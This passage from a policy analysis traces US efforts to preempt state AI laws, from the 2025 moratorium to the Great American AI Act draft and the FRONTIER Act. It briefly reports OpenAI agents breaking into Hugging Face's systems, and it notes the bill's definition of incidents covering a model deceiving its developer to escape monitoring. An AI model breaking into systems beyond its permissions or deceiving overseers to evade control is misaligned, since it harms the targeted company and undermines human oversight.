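In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to satisfy the Byrd rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress argued that his wording put the states' share of the entire $42.5 billion programme at risk, not just the $500 million he was adding. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she turned against it, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

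On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates Senate opposition to the idea, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed. Even the Center for American Progress, which welcomed the removal, attributed the defeat to poor drafting and the reconciliation rules.

### "A messaging amendment"

At the Incompas summit in February 2026, Obernolte said the moratorium had been "a messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation about which areas of AI regulation belonged to the states. He said he had never expected it to get out of Energy and Commerce, was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, and wasn't surprised when the Senate removed it, Route Fifty reported.

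Some of this fits what he said at the time. During the markup he told colleagues that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". He also said the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed a preemptive law, according to a summary of the *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). A week later he said he hoped it would last "months, not years" and that it was important to "send the message" that everyone had to come to the table. He evidently saw the moratorium as a way to force a negotiation. But nothing in the text ended the ban early, so if the negotiation had failed, the states would have had to wait the full ten years.

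The rest of his account is hard to believe. Guthrie had put the moratorium in the committee's original text, so it was not an amendment, and the only amendment about it was Pallone's attempt to take it out. Republicans had a majority on the committee and defeated every change that Democrats proposed to that part of the bill. The moratorium could have failed there only if several Republicans had defied their chairman.

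Obernolte defended the moratorium as necessary for the government's own use of AI. On June 26, five weeks after the House vote, he told another hearing that it would put more self-driving cars on the road, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025). He may well have doubted its chances in the Senate, as many observers did. But he spent weeks promoting it as a law with practical effects, not as a gesture, and he played that down when he later described it.

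### The defence bill and Trump's executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard". The Congressional Progressive Caucus voted to oppose any preemption provision, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders opposing it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded on December 2 that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

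Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. A president cannot cancel state laws on his own, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to explore preemption under their existing powers, and called for a proposal for a federal law.

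Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department had met its deadline by late June 2026. The department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked it. Jung pointed out that lawsuits are a poor substitute for an act of Congress because they can challenge only one law at a time and require proof that each one is unconstitutional.

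Obernolte praised the order, especially its exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI. He called them "very helpful" and hoped they would reassure people that states would keep a role. But although the exemptions restricted what the White House could ask Congress to preempt, they did not stop the Justice Department from suing over laws on the same subjects.

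In February 2026, Obernolte called for preemption and federal rules in one bill and hoped that Congress could skip another moratorium. This position was much closer to what he had said a year earlier, before the moratorium. It was also the only realistic course left. The Institute for Law & AI had concluded that, outside budget reconciliation, no new moratorium was likely to pass without substantive federal rules.

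## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act of 2026

Obernolte needed a Democratic co-author to put preemption and federal rules in the same bill. He spent months looking for one before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had motivated her to support the bill.

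On June 4, 2026, the two released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them.

The draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Obernolte gave up a good deal, since a year earlier he had supported a moratorium with no federal rules. Trahan took a political risk. That week, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, ArcaMax reported.

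In a joint op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Obernolte had usually defended uniform rules on behalf of start-ups. The op-ed defended them on behalf of the people they protect, an argument that suited a Democratic co-author much better.

The rest of the draft covered research, cybersecurity and jobs. It incorporated a dozen bipartisan bills, four of them Obernolte's, and would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

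### Federal duties in the June draft

The main duties fell on developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and the heaviest began at $500 million. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) said most companies that merely use AI in their daily operations would have no such duties.

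According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a large developer would have had to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The developer would have had 15 days to tell CAISI if someone stole a model's weights, and 24 hours to report any incident that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

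A large developer would also have needed a review every six months by an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check the quality of the developer's framework and whether the developer followed it. Checking quality matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework.

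Bullock thought licences would also reduce a conflict of interest. Illinois' frontier AI law, SB 315, lets developers choose and pay auditors that no regulator has licensed, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble. CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's licence. But he found no clear penalty for a developer that gave its auditor access and then ignored the auditor's advice.

The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it through 2029. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Much would still have depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

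Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law. Employees fired for reporting a violation of federal AI law could win reinstatement and double back pay. Bullock considered this protection nearly redundant, because California already covers reports of lawbreaking. A worker who warned the government about a dangerous but legal project would have had no protection under the draft.

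According to DLA Piper, the publication and audit duties would have expired after three years along with the preemption. Trahan's office mentions an end date only for the preemption.

### Which state laws the draft would have displaced

The House draft bill would have overridden only some state AI laws. Its preemption clause covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety testing. General laws, lawsuits under common law and rules on AI after its release would have survived. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) correctly reported that the override was partial, while Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described preemption of state AI laws in general.

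California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, would have been overridden. Trahan's office agreed, and objected that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

The draft would also have ended California's power to enforce SB 53, although Trahan's office listed that law among those the draft would "federalize", separately from those it would "preempt". Congress would have replaced SB 53 with similar federal duties, which California's attorney general could help enforce. The draft had no such replacement for AB 2013 for most of the developers that law covers.

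New York's rule on chatbots and self-harm would probably have survived. It applies to chatbots already offered to the public, and companies could comply by detecting messages about self-harm and showing a crisis line, without retraining the model.

Other laws are harder to classify. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its drafters call it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain animals. Federal law barred the state from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the sales ban in effect did that. By the same reasoning, a child-safety law for chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

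Bullock also thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The sponsors presumably didn't want that, and Houchin had praised the draft for preserving states' ability to protect children.

### Objections to the June draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, whose leaders include Ted Lieu, opposed the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock, also a critic, asked which bill did meet it, since no one in Congress had publicly introduced a better framework for frontier AI safety.

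Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The consumer group's J.B. Branch argued that it took powers from the states in exchange for safeguards Congress might never write. That criticism did not fit the sections on frontier developers, which contained binding duties with deadlines and fines. Branch had a stronger case in complaining that the draft did not address discrimination in housing and jobs, AI companions or young people's mental health. States could still have regulated many of those uses, but the draft offered no federal replacement for any related state rules on AI development that it overrode.

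Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended state lawmakers as a backstop while Congress stalled. He objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. State lawmakers could reasonably see the draft as a poor deal even if they wanted a federal law. Scott Wiener, for example, was open to a national version of SB 53, but the draft would have displaced much more than that law.

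Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the bill. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee. Axios reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so Obernolte couldn't count on his own party's support either.

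Bullock's objection was the most useful to the sponsors because he explained how to meet it. He thought the federal duties were the best yet proposed but that the preemption made the draft harmful overall. It would block laws that states might otherwise pass through 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny. He proposed one-to-one preemption, under which Congress would override state rules only on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, because it was supplying its own rules on those subjects.

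The sponsors responded to worries about the future by pointing to the three-year limit, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged. It might have, but given the history of federal privacy legislation, states have little reason to count on that. Her office also signalled to Bullock that it might strengthen the whistleblower and audit sections.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

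Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026) described it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The sponsors left out the sections on jobs, research and cybersecurity and rewrote much of the rest. The table compares the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

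| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations, with no revenue minimum |
| Larger developers | Over $500 million in revenue | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Audits | Licensed auditor every six months for all large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus a licensed auditor at least every six months for very large ones |
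| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | No provision |
| Overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no set budget |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same for most duties, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
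| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Emergency orders | No provision | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model |

Several of the changes brought the bill closer to the state laws it would displace. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident and require them to disclose their owners. The FRONTIER Act includes both requirements. Its definition of an incident also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, which the state laws included and the June draft did not.

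The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, a limit that state laws have and the June draft lacked. The model must also have helped with a biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded human control. The definition therefore excludes cases such as a model slowly harming thousands of people through bad medical advice.

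Under the new spending thresholds, a laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would fall outside both upper tiers, because each requires revenue as well as spending. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as they well might, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

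The auditors' standard is permissive, since safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore approve a fairly dangerous model that promised enormous benefits. Developers must answer the auditor's recommendations within 14 days, and the auditor must then give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. This partly addresses Bullock's complaint, but the bill still leaves it to later regulations to specify when a developer must fix a problem.

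### Preemption that is narrower but permanent

The preemption clause changed the most, and in the direction Bullock wanted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the clause as matching the duties the bill imposes, and identifies SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

The bill would still override SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but the law's whistleblower protections appear to survive because the clause doesn't cover them. AB 2013 also appears to survive, since a summary of training data has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. New York's chatbot rule is less likely to be overridden than before. The bill expressly protects state laws on the use of AI, harm to minors and state governments' purchases.

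The wording still needs work. The clause forbids states to enforce "new substantive obligations" without defining "new", so a court could question whether it covers SB 53, which is already in force. The part on incident reports refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. Congress might therefore unintentionally preempt a state law requiring developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide.

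The clause also protects every AI developer from these state duties, including smaller developers that would have no federal duties in their place. It has no end date, although in June the sponsors had presented the three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. A permanent ban is easier to defend when it covers a narrow subject, but if the federal rules proved too weak, states would have to persuade Congress to act.

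In the announcement from Obernolte's office, Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to produce a better bill. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in this Congress. Most of the objections above concerned only the June draft, and the new text's narrower preemption addresses a good part of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the new text's narrowness, which is partly a result of displacing fewer state laws.

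### Emergency powers

The sponsors added emergency orders after the Commerce Department's June 12 export controls on Anthropic's models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argued that the case showed how governments and developers face uncertainty without a clear law. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer has not released it.

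If an auditor finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon and that the danger is imminent, the auditor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison.

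These procedures are far better than improvising with export controls. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present for years without a catastrophe being close. The word "imminent" may therefore limit the Secretary less than it seems to. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so a developer might lose its main product for weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

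The bill also bars everyone in the federal government, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this ban by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as ordinary trade policy.

### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Arguing for the bill, Houchin said that escapes like the one she cited shouldn't be kept secret. The break-in gave the sponsors a timely argument but probably had little influence on the text, which is dated July 22.

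It also led to an effort to add containment rules. A developer would probably have to report a similar escape within 72 hours as a loss of control, and large developers would have to summarize the risks of their internal models for the government every three months. But the bill doesn't specify how securely a developer must isolate a model during testing. The Under Secretary could perhaps require secure isolation when setting minimum standards for safety frameworks, though a rule in the statute would be harder for a reluctant administration to avoid.

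### Prospects after the midterms

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no further action. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will almost certainly expire with this Congress in January 2027.

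Democrats will then control both chambers. Frank Pallone, who tried to strike the 2025 moratorium, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren to chair Science. Obernolte will need their agreement even to get a vote in committee. A Democrat, perhaps Trahan, would probably have to lead the next version.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump's signature. Trump wants one federal standard, so a bill that left the states entirely free would be hard to get past him. The FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption is therefore a more plausible starting point than the June draft. Democrats could reasonably ask to restore the whistleblower protections, set an end date for the preemption and increase funding for the agency that enforces the law. Obernolte could easily accept the first, since he already sponsors a separate House bill to protect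 AI whistleblowers.
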